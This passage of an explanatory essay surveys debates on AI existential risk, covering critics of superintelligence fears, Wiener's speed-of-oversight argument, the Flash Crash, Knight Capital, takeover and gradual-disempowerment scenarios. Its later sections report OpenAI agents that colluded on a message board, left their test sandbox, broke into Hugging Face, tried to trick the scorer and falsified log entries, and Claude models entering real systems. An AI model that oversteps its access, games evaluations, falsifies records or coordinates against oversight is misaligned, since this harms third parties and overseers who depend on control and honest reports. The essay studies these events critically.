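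O'Sullivan's main example is OpenAI's crisis of November 2023. The board tried to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candour. Employees whom the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its main funder, offered to hire them. Altman returned and the board members resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that companies drop the language of saving humanity when it conflicts with profit.

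The science writer Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), finds it odd that Coxon's resignation caused a panic when Bostrom and Stephen Hawking had given similar warnings years earlier. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by drawing on a long history of stories about intelligent machines and promoting a myth of brilliant men whose inventions most people can't understand. In his view, journalists then assume that the people who make the technology must know best. Ball doesn't think the companies are simply lying, and suspects that they now believe the myth themselves.

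Cegłowski compares belief in superintelligence to a religion for atheists, who imagine building a god instead of worshipping one. He says it has an all-powerful being, an approaching end of the world and a constant need for money. He asks his audience to imagine robed visitors who live in a remote compound, speak in unison and give a flawless argument that a UFO will reach Earth in two years. Someone taking what he calls the inside view would judge the argument, while someone taking the outside view would conclude from how the visitors dress, live and speak that they belong to a cult.

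In October 2026, Alexander replied to critics who had accused AI companies of exaggerating the danger to advertise their products, distract people from present harms, or win regulations that would shut out smaller competitors. He called all these stories "clearly false". He argued first that researchers outside the companies are just as worried. Most respondents to the 2024 survey were academics with no company ties, and 72% of all respondents wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. Some people have also risked large sums to give warnings. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity.

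Alexander adds that company leaders had the same fears before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, did not yet work in the technology industry in October 2013, when he joined Yudkowsky and others to discuss how to deal with the danger. The record of that discussion runs to 62 pages. Alexander also thinks the supposed plots would be very stupid.

His evidence makes a deliberate plot much less likely. It is a much weaker reply to Ball, who accepts that the companies are sincere, or to Cegłowski, who compares the belief to a religion, since religions have sincere believers too. O'Sullivan could also accept that Amodei meant what he said in 2013 and still argue that the belief now helps Anthropic raise money.

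### What motives can show

A motive is a reason to discount someone's word, but not to believe the opposite. If an electrician says a house needs rewiring, the owner should get a second opinion, but the electrician's interest in the job doesn't make the wiring safe. Motives therefore matter most when the public has only a company's word, for example about an unreleased model, and least when anyone can inspect the reasoning, as with the orthogonality thesis. The same applies to sceptics. LeCun's company might suffer if governments restricted advanced AI, but this doesn't show that he is wrong to be calm.

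Motives and myths can also explain why a belief is popular. If people would believe in superintelligence whether or not it was coming, the number of believers is weak evidence that it is. This weakens any argument that relies on surveys or famous names, including part of Alexander's, but it doesn't affect arguments about how AI works. O'Sullivan says his proposals, such as giving citizens and workers more say over AI, don't depend on whether superintelligence arrives. Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss believers as charlatans, because they include AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records. A forecasting record is better evidence than fame, because it comes from predictions that others could check.

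### Resemblance to science fiction

Fear of superintelligence is linked to science fiction. Vinge wrote novels, and O'Sullivan traces the fear through Isaac Asimov's robots and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that such stories can supply metaphors and thought experiments but not valid predictions, because their inventions only have to be imaginable within the story, not possible in the real world, and because writers shape the stories for dramatic effect.

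The appearance of superintelligence in films is no reason to believe in it or to reject it. Novelists described trips to the Moon long before engineers managed one, but they also described time machines, which nobody has built.

The label "overactive imagination" is more useful as a warning about vivid stories. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that people who fear AI start with a couple of assumptions and build a long chain of abstract reasoning, adding one doubtful assumption after another. Each added assumption makes the whole chain less likely, but it can make the story more convincing. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated this effect in 1983. They asked one group how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people that year, and another group how likely it was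 that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The second group gave the higher probability, even though any such flood in California would also be a flood in North America.

"AI 2027" contains many details of this sort. In the passages that Pinker quotes, the AI first ends poverty and cures most diseases, and the Dow Jones index passes one million. It later uses biological weapons, which it sets off with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill survivors in bunkers and submarines. Readers gripped by the story are unlikely to work out that ten independent details, each 90% likely, have only about a 35% chance of all coming true.

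Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. The drones and the chemical spray may be very unlikely, but an AI that wanted to kill people would not need those particular tools. Pinker's mockery of the scenario is a good reason to doubt its details, but a much weaker reason to doubt that something similar could happen. The scenario's dates also need careful reading, because its authors gave 2027 as their single most likely year when they published it, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

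In his twenties, Cegłowski used to listen to a late-night radio show about conspiracies while driving home through the forests of Vermont. He sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He says that AI scenarios give him the same feeling. He learned from the show that he was easy to persuade, which is a reason to check an argument more carefully but not a flaw in the argument itself.

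### Harms that sceptics accept

Most of these critics do not think AI is harmless. Pinker wrote that "the dangers of AI are real" in the title of his letter's summary, and he objects that doomerism may be counterproductive. Robbins (2026), in the satirical commentary *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, observes that Pinker and Alexander agree that AI is dangerous and needs regulation, and that they disagree mainly about what kind of thing it is. Kaplan wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful systems.

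O'Sullivan is more worried about what AI already does to people. Amazon's warehouses use devices that plan workers' routes, track their bathroom breaks and automatically fire those who fall behind. Hundreds of thousands of content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, look at scenes of child abuse and violence so that AI can learn to filter them, and many suffer psychological trauma. He argues that talk of extinction draws attention and regulation away from these harms. One of his examples, an American executive order, is weak because President Trump had revoked it in January 2025, almost a year before the essay appeared. Concern about one danger need not reduce concern about another, and O'Sullivan does not measure how much attention has shifted.

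Newport thinks the pursuit of superintelligence causes harm even if nobody ever achieves it, because people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race will care less about the damage they do on the way. He blames this attitude for the break-in at Hugging Face. In his view, OpenAI took a common kind of agent, removed restrictions on it and ran it with poor containment to do well on a hacking test. Newport compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest. He wants outside intervention to make the companies follow ordinary safety rules, and he expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if they carry on as they are.

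## The case that AI can be dangerous before it surpasses human intelligence

Newport's fear of "cyber mayhem" doesn't depend on superintelligence, and the reasoning behind such fears is older than Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), set out this reasoning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener rejected the common assumption at the time that a machine could produce only what its makers had put into it, and that they could therefore interrupt it or change its course whenever they liked.

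Wiener thought others had overlooked the importance of speed. Machines already worked much faster and more precisely than people over a limited range of tasks. Someone might understand what a machine was doing only long after it had finished, when criticism would be useless. Similarly, a car may hit a wall before its driver sees the danger and can stop. Wiener credited the machines of his day with some degree of thinking and even originality. He still considered the human brain far better at the higher kinds of reasoning, but argued that machines could outperform people at a task "even when machines do not in any way transcend man's intelligence".

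Applied to today's AI, the argument has four steps:

1. People build AI to process more information than they can, and to do it faster.
2. Even a system that is less intelligent than a person therefore exceeds people in speed and volume.
3. People can't check all of its work in time.
4. If the system also has authority to act, its errors or unintended aims can take effect before anyone intervenes.

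Whether such a system has already surpassed people depends on whether speed counts as part of intelligence. Either way, the argument requires only narrow superhuman ability, which chess programs have had for decades.

### Sources of danger other than intelligence

A machine's speed matters because its owner needs both a way to stop it and enough time to learn that it should be stopped. Wiener compared the problem to ataxia, a disorder in which patients may have healthy muscles but can't stand up because the muscles send back no information about where their limbs are. Likewise, the owner of a fast machine may have a working off switch but not know until too late when to use it. In the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and almost drowns, although the broom is no cleverer than he is. Even a slow machine can do harm if its owner finds out about the problem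 too late. Wiener imagined a factory owner who programs his plant to make as many bottles as possible and goes bankrupt because he learns about the unsold bottles six months after he should have stopped production.

When an AI system makes a large number of decisions, people struggle to review them all, even if the system makes each one slowly. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each decision can check 240 in an eight-hour day. If a system makes 100,000 decisions a day, checking them all would take more than 400 reviewers, and a firm would save little by using the system.

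The volume of AI work can grow quickly because AI systems can be copied. As Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a human expert needs years of training, while anyone with enough computing power can run another copy of a trained AI system. The copies also work without getting tired.

Copies of an AI program also share its faults. Suppose 10,000 officials each have a 1% chance of misreading a new rule about benefits, and they read it independently. About 100 will get it wrong, and their colleagues will probably notice the odd results. If 10,000 copies of one program read the rule instead, there is a 99% chance that they all get it right and a 1% chance that they all get it wrong. The average number of errors is the same, but the officials have almost no chance of all being wrong at once. Copies are also less useful for checking each other's work. If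 two doctors independently miss a tumour 5% of the time, both will miss it in only 0.25% of cases, but two copies of a program that always gives the same answer will both miss it in 5%. Copies of a language model vary more in their answers, which reduces this effect, but they still share the same training and any blind spots it left.

Opacity makes AI systems harder to check, even when there is time to check them. By 1960, checkers programs could learn to beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. The programmers knew how the learning worked, but Wiener thought they no longer effectively understood how the machine reached its conclusions. Nobody can read a modern system's aims from its billions of weights either, so a reviewer may not know which outputs to examine more closely.

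An AI system with authority to act can carry out its own mistakes. If a program only drafts a payment, someone may notice an extra zero before the money leaves, but if it also sends the payment, nobody has that chance. Narayanan and Kapoor propose limiting what a system may do on its own, but Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to discourage such limits. A company whose staff approve every decision could lose business to one that lets its AI decide, and governments would feel similar pressure from rival states.

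Wiener's most extreme example was a learning machine that decides when to fire a country's weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the scoring in those games did not match what the country wanted, the machine might achieve a winning score while destroying the country. He concluded that people who can't interrupt a machine need to be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

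### The Flash Crash and Knight Capital

Financial markets let simple programs trade quickly and on their own authority long before chatbots existed. At 2.32 pm on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The price of these contracts follows an index of large American companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official report, according to which the program aimed to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast the sale went. It therefore sold faster when other people and programs traded more.

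The price fell 5.1% in about 13 minutes. By then, standing offers to buy the contract had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The panic had already spread to ordinary shares and, for a few minutes, cut the market's value by $1 trillion, according to WatersTechnology's *Flash Crash One Year Later* (2011). In the 20 minutes after 2:40 p.m., more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those just before.

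The selling program followed its users' instructions. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the agency that regulates futures trading, wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit", since bad economic news from Europe had made the markets nervous all day. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, made the crash worse but did not cause it. Their programs took the last contracts at each price before slower traders could react. Much of the damage therefore came from separate programs reacting to one another, which testing each program alone might not have revealed.

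On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a trading firm in New Jersey, sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the markets regulator, the SEC (2013). In 2005 the firm had moved a piece of code and broken an old function, which it left in its system although nobody intended to use it again. In late July 2012 it installed new code incorrectly, and some customers' orders then set off the old function, which could not detect when an order was complete and so kept sending more. A clerk who made the same mistake at one order a minute would have sent 45 orders in that time, while the program sent almost 1,500 a second.

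Knight bought and sold 397 million shares and eventually lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the fault ran. The loss pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The machine's speed was only part of the problem, because staff had time to prevent the loss. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent them 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails had not been designed as alarms and nobody acted on them.

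### What 10,000 agents did in 88 hours

Today's AI agents produce far more work for a supervisor to follow. In September 2026 OpenAI used them to solve a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and the answer came about 88 hours after the first agents started.

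If all 10,000 agents worked for the whole 88 hours, they put in 880,000 hours of work, which would take one person working 2,000 hours a year 440 years.

This doesn't mean that the agents did 440 years of human work. OpenAI moved many of them over from other problems partway through, so the true number of hours is probably lower. The amount of thinking in an agent-hour also varies. An agent can write more in an hour than a mathematician writes in weeks, but much of it may lead nowhere or repeat other agents' work. And ten thousand workers who start together can't build on each other's results as one person could build on their own over centuries, because many of the results they would need don't exist yet.

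OpenAI's staff chose the problem, encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and passed the most useful findings from one group to another. The agents' approach came from two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Scientific American. Because the agents had this help, the calculation doesn't show how long a human team would have taken.

It is better evidence of how much there was to supervise. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on the problem, and someone reading one a minute would need 22 working years to finish them. The agents also produced about 130 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models write. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading them all would take more than 3,000 working years. OpenAI says it monitored the agents throughout, but people can have read only a tiny fraction of the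 agents' output.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". If the total was below $10 million, each agent-hour cost less than about $12, based on the full count of hours. Few organisations can spend millions on one problem, but those that can have a strong reason to run thousands of agents.

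Another OpenAI model translated the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so people could trust the result without reading the messages. The translation and checking took 17 hours. A company has no similar automatic test for whether 10,000 agents have negotiated fair contracts or treated its customers honestly.

### Calculators, circuit breakers and audits

Processing more information than people can is not enough to make an AI dangerous. A pocket calculator processes numbers faster than any person, but it is harmless, mainly because it has no authority. It displays a number, and a person decides what to do with it.

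Kulveit and colleagues instead contrast a calculator, which does the arithmetic but leaves a person to understand when it applies, with AI, which can increasingly do both. That explains why people are likely to hand AI much more of their work. It doesn't explain Knight's loss, since the faulty program understood no more about the stock market than a calculator does and was dangerous because it was connected to the market.

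Markets also offer the best evidence that people can control machines faster than themselves. At 2.45 during the Flash Crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the futures contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised, and it rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes. Nobody had to think faster than the trading programs, because the safeguard's designers had decided in advance when it should act. The SEC told Congress that the exchanges later cancelled trades in 286 securities because the prices had been so far from normal. Exchange owners then endorsed proposals for new trading limits, according to the Associated Press (2010).

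The safeguard worked under favourable conditions. Its designers knew what to watch for, a market could stop for five seconds without hurting anyone, and the exchanges could cancel many of the worst trades. But nobody could undo the harm if an agent published a hospital's patient records. Automatic controls also help only if firms have installed them. The SEC adopted a rule requiring them in 2010, yet two years later Knight still had no control that compared the orders leaving its system with the orders coming in, which would probably have exposed the fault within seconds.

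Another reply is that inspectors can audit a random sample of decisions instead of checking them all. If 1% of a system's decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one bad decision. But if one decision in a million is disastrous, a sample of the same size has only a 0.03% chance of including one. Random audits therefore work well for common mistakes and are weakest against rare, disastrous ones.

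These objections narrow the argument but don't refute it. A system less intelligent than people can do serious harm before they stop it if it works faster or in greater volume than they can check, can act on something that matters, and has a fault or unintended aim that no automatic control catches in time. Knight's system met all three conditions. The argument shows that AI can be dangerous without superior intelligence, but it doesn't establish that most AI systems are dangerous, how likely the three conditions are to occur together, or how large the harm could become. Knight's error nearly destroyed one firm, and the Flash Crash lasted about 36 minutes.

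### Hundreds of millions of human-level systems

The argument needs more premises to get from a costly accident to an existential catastrophe. Holden Karnofsky supplied one set in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog, Cold Takes. He then helped to run Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking. Karnofsky argues that AI systems could overpower humanity through numbers even if they could do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more.

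Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, and the calculation relies on this difference. Adapting an earlier forecast by Cotra, Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The operations used for training would therefore be enough to run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or a little over 300 million years. Equivalently, the computers that trained the system could run about 300 million copies for a year. This is more than 100 times the personnel of the American armed forces and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and run more copies.

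The result depends heavily on the inputs. If running each copy took 100 times as much computing power and training took no more than before, the starting population would be about 3 million. That would be a large workforce, but it would not rival humanity, at least until it grew. OpenAI's 10,000 agents were one three-hundredth of that number, and they did not match humans at everything a remote worker does.

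Karnofsky also assumes, for the sake of argument, that the systems want to overthrow humanity and work together to do it, and his essay considers only whether they could succeed. He responds to the objection that people could unplug the computers by saying that the systems might recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them, or deceive the company that runs them. He doesn't think it would help much for many countries and companies to have their own AI, because the balance of power between them would mean little if the AI systems on every side cooperated against people. He expects some warning signs, but notes that revolts can spread quickly despite warning signs once people see a chance of winning.

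The weakest part of the scenario is the assumption that so many AIs would cooperate. Copies of one system might share an aim, just as they share a fault, but rival companies train different systems, and the calculation doesn't show that these would take the same side. Karnofsky's scenario may also involve superintelligence after all. Weyl, who regards superintelligence as collective, could say that 300 million tireless experts who cooperate perfectly are a superintelligence, even if each is only as capable as a person. Still, the essay shows that the balance of power could shift without any single machine being a genius.

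### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control of its future even if no AI system turns against people and each does roughly what its owner asks.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people act deliberately, such as by voting, striking or refusing to buy from a company, and partly because these institutions need people. Farmers, drivers and baristas get coffee to a customer because they want to earn money, and the customer can pay because someone needs the customer's work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for over a century. They think this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

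If AI did most of the work more cheaply than people, companies and governments would depend less on them. Wages would fall, and people would have less influence as customers. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their people. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces would not need their consent.

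The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, people could still buy food, but they would rely on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that profited from AI could also spend money to change laws and public opinion in AI's favour.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people stay comfortable, and may even get richer, but have less and less influence over how the economy develops. In a more severe outcome, people can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Even the milder outcome could be an existential catastrophe, because the loss of influence could be permanent.

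This is a slower version of Wiener's problem. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast, large and complex for people to supervise closely, so owners would have formal control of systems they couldn't follow. However, their account needs AI that can replace people in almost every role, including management and government. It shows that people could lose control without a sudden leap to superintelligence, but not that today's agents are capable enough to cause this. Their evidence is also indirect. The oil states they cite still have human rulers and human armies, and labour's share of the American economy held steady while electricity and computers took over many tasks. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex work, whereas AI might be able to do that work too.

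### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

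In the decisive case, the harm comes from one system that can reach almost everything and keeps getting stronger. In the accumulative case, many systems each damage some part of society, and the damage in one part makes the others more fragile. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. By then, fake videos have made public debate almost impossible, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. A healthier society might have survived the blackout, but in this one markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

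Kasirzadeh's story ends in collapse, while in Kulveit and colleagues' account the economy may keep growing without most people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies both as gradual loss of control, in which many AI systems contribute and no single event decides the outcome. Making one system safer would do little to reduce such a risk, and the paper instead recommends managing how society adopts AI and ensuring that people can still meet their needs.

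Kasirzadeh considers the objection that humanity has survived the collapse of past civilisations. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread worldwide, but weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, because most economies and supply chains recovered.

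Karnofsky sides with the objectors. He considers mass unemployment and AI propaganda real concerns, but he wrote that if they were the biggest ones, he would probably still be working to help people in poor countries. He worries most about AI systems that try to defeat humanity, because civilisation has survived world wars and huge changes in how people live without seeming close to collapse. So it is possible to believe that AI could threaten human survival without being superintelligent, and still reject the accumulative route.

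Accounts of gradual AI risk also tend to leave out people who fight back. Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse, but none that slows AI down. People who lose their jobs or their say in government may organise, strike or vote for restrictions, and a single shocking event can reverse a trend that looked unstoppable. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but expect it to fail because AI would weaken workers' bargaining power and help governments stop protests before they grow. That is more plausible late in the process, when people have already lost much of their influence, than at the start.

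The prospect of resistance doesn't entirely reassure Jedlička. He thinks the expectation of superintelligence could set off a major social conflict even if no one ever builds it. Similarly, a financially sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money.

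## What AI agents and their users have already done

Knight Capital's trading program caused damage because of a fault in its code and could not look for ways around its owner's controls. In July 2026, AI agents got around OpenAI's controls while the company was testing how well they could hack. They left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI did not find out for about a week.

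### The break-in

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to exploit a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, and submit it as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the trouble came from a research model used only internally. It was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released model that played a smaller part.

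Much of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from 7 to 13 July, including the models' written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026) notes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI did not pay for the work.

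On 8 July an agent decided it could not solve its task without cheating and left a message where other agents could find it. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had replied or posted their own messages. Over the week about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many of the others had finished or had not yet started. METR and Redwood estimated that 90% of the agents active on the board when the attack began took part in it, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. Hugging Face later counted roughly 17,600 automated actions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

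The attack peaked from 11 to 13 July. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for one of its security tools. In an early statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had also used four accounts on four other online services.

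The harm was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign that the intruder tampered with the models or data that the public downloads. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and advised its users to replace theirs. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

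Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI, without knowing whose agents were responsible. It then tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff switched to a model they could run on their own computers, and did work in hours that would usually take days. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate their own agents, and on 21 July the company publicly admitted responsibility.

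### What the agents were trying to do

METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI had first said that the agents broke in to steal the answers to the test. METR and Redwood found that within four hours of making contact on the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. However, the agents had read a published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating.

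The agents were wrong about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had found the flag, so days of hacking did not improve their scores.

The test conditions encouraged the agents to look for other ways to succeed. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of those may have been impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had also let some agents reason for far longer than its customers can, and they rarely gave up.

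The transcripts suggest that at least some of the agents knew they might be doing something wrong. One agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Another wrote that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after a different agent posted the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part, including one that called the intrusion "clearly unethical" and left the group. In July, before the transcripts were public, Fortune (2026) had reported that the models may not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

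The agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions. METR and Redwood found deliberately false entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, although the entries they saw were small, obvious tests. The agents usually targeted the scorer and seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people. But people rely on the same records to find out what an agent has done, so a successful method of falsifying them would have misled people too.

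The investigation had limits. METR and Redwood searched the huge volume of messages for patterns using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They had also agreed with OpenAI to study only the agents' behaviour and reasoning, so they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how far the break-in had spread. The public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's account of its safeguards and on the two companies' account of the spread.

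### The warnings that OpenAI missed

The behaviour had begun two months earlier. On 8 May OpenAI accidentally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet exercise, which relied on online files the agent could not reach. The agent looked for another way to get them, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article about the company's technical report. Four days later another agent left a note asking others for a missing file, and agents in separate training exercises were soon exchanging messages.

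OpenAI had several chances to act before the attack:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity. The staff on call traced it to agents using the board but decided they did not need to stop the test.
- On 4 July the agents' activity became so heavy that it crashed an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service, which also erased the board, and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. The agents had a new board the next day.

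The people in charge of the July repair did not know that the message board existed or how much the agents had used it. They fixed the faults they could see and restarted the tests with the same kind of agents.

To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI also ran them without the filters that normally stop customers from using them to hack. It also skipped its usual monitoring of the models' written reasoning during these tests. The company later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring after studying the incident. In later tests, the models' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI used the settings and instructions from the public version of ChatGPT.

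OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. It found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round obstacles in ways nobody intended, which may have taught them to keep doing so. It called the break-in a "warning shot" and, according to CyberScoop, the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) disclosed that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during tests in which the models were wrongly told they had no internet access. Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed the models'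 recklessness and their habit of explaining away evidence that the systems were real.

### An early loss of control?

Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, takes the most alarming view. The personal post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* compares July's events with the typical cheating researchers had documented six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it passed. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together for days, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. To Cotra, this felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

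The takeover Cotra describes would start inside an AI company. A group of agents would secretly keep itself running and interfere with the systems meant to detect it. It would then draw in newer, more capable models as the company built them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the company, and later of the governments and armies that depended on the company's products. Cotra wrote at the end of August that agents would probably be capable of the first step, staying hidden inside a company, within six months, but she did not predict a takeover by then.

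Her 50% is an impression, not a measurement. The agents in July were trying to get a better test score, which is very different from trying to run a company, and Cotra agrees that they made little effort to hide from people. They did show that such agents can cooperate on a large scale without anyone asking them to. Cooperation was the weakest assumption in Karnofsky's argument that human-level systems could overpower humanity by working together. But about 95% of the attackers ran the same model, both models came from one company, and OpenAI had trained its agents to work in teams on other tasks. The agents also got in each other's way. None of this shows that systems from rival companies would side with each other against people.

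Whether the July episode was a loss of control depends on how strictly one defines the term. OpenAI failed to stop its agents mainly because it did not know what they were doing. Once it knew, it stopped the test runs, then deactivated and encrypted the research model. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the episode an early example of AI that has "gone rogue", but points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's computers. OpenAI could still switch them off, which would have been much harder if they had been running on machines around the world. The new message board is more worrying because it appeared a day after OpenAI resumed testing with a system it thought was repaired.

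### A failure of ordinary engineering?

Heidy Khlaaf thinks talk of rogue machines is a distraction. She is a former OpenAI safety engineer who now works at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies. In an interview for PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), she blamed OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering practices that could have prevented the incident. According to AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, she thinks OpenAI benefits from suggesting that its models have intentions of their own, because this excuses the company and makes its products look powerful.

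The missed warnings support much of her criticism. A company that sees agents reaching the internet without permission in May should not still be running similar agents without proper monitoring in July. Routine care could have revealed the problem much sooner, but it might not have contained the agents, because they used some flaws that nobody had known about.

Poor security explains how this could happen, but not why the AI agents acted as they did. Researchers told Axios that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI now trains its models to stop and ask for help when a task is impossible, which would be unnecessary if security were the only problem.

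Kaplan, the Stanford lecturer who compared intelligence to beauty or virtue, accepts that agents bring real risks. But in an October interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he said the public worries that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity, and he called this "complete and absolute nonsense". He compares chatbots, but not agents, to a dog that can bark but can't bite. He wants the public debate to focus on near and obvious risks, such as cybersecurity and companies' liability for their products.

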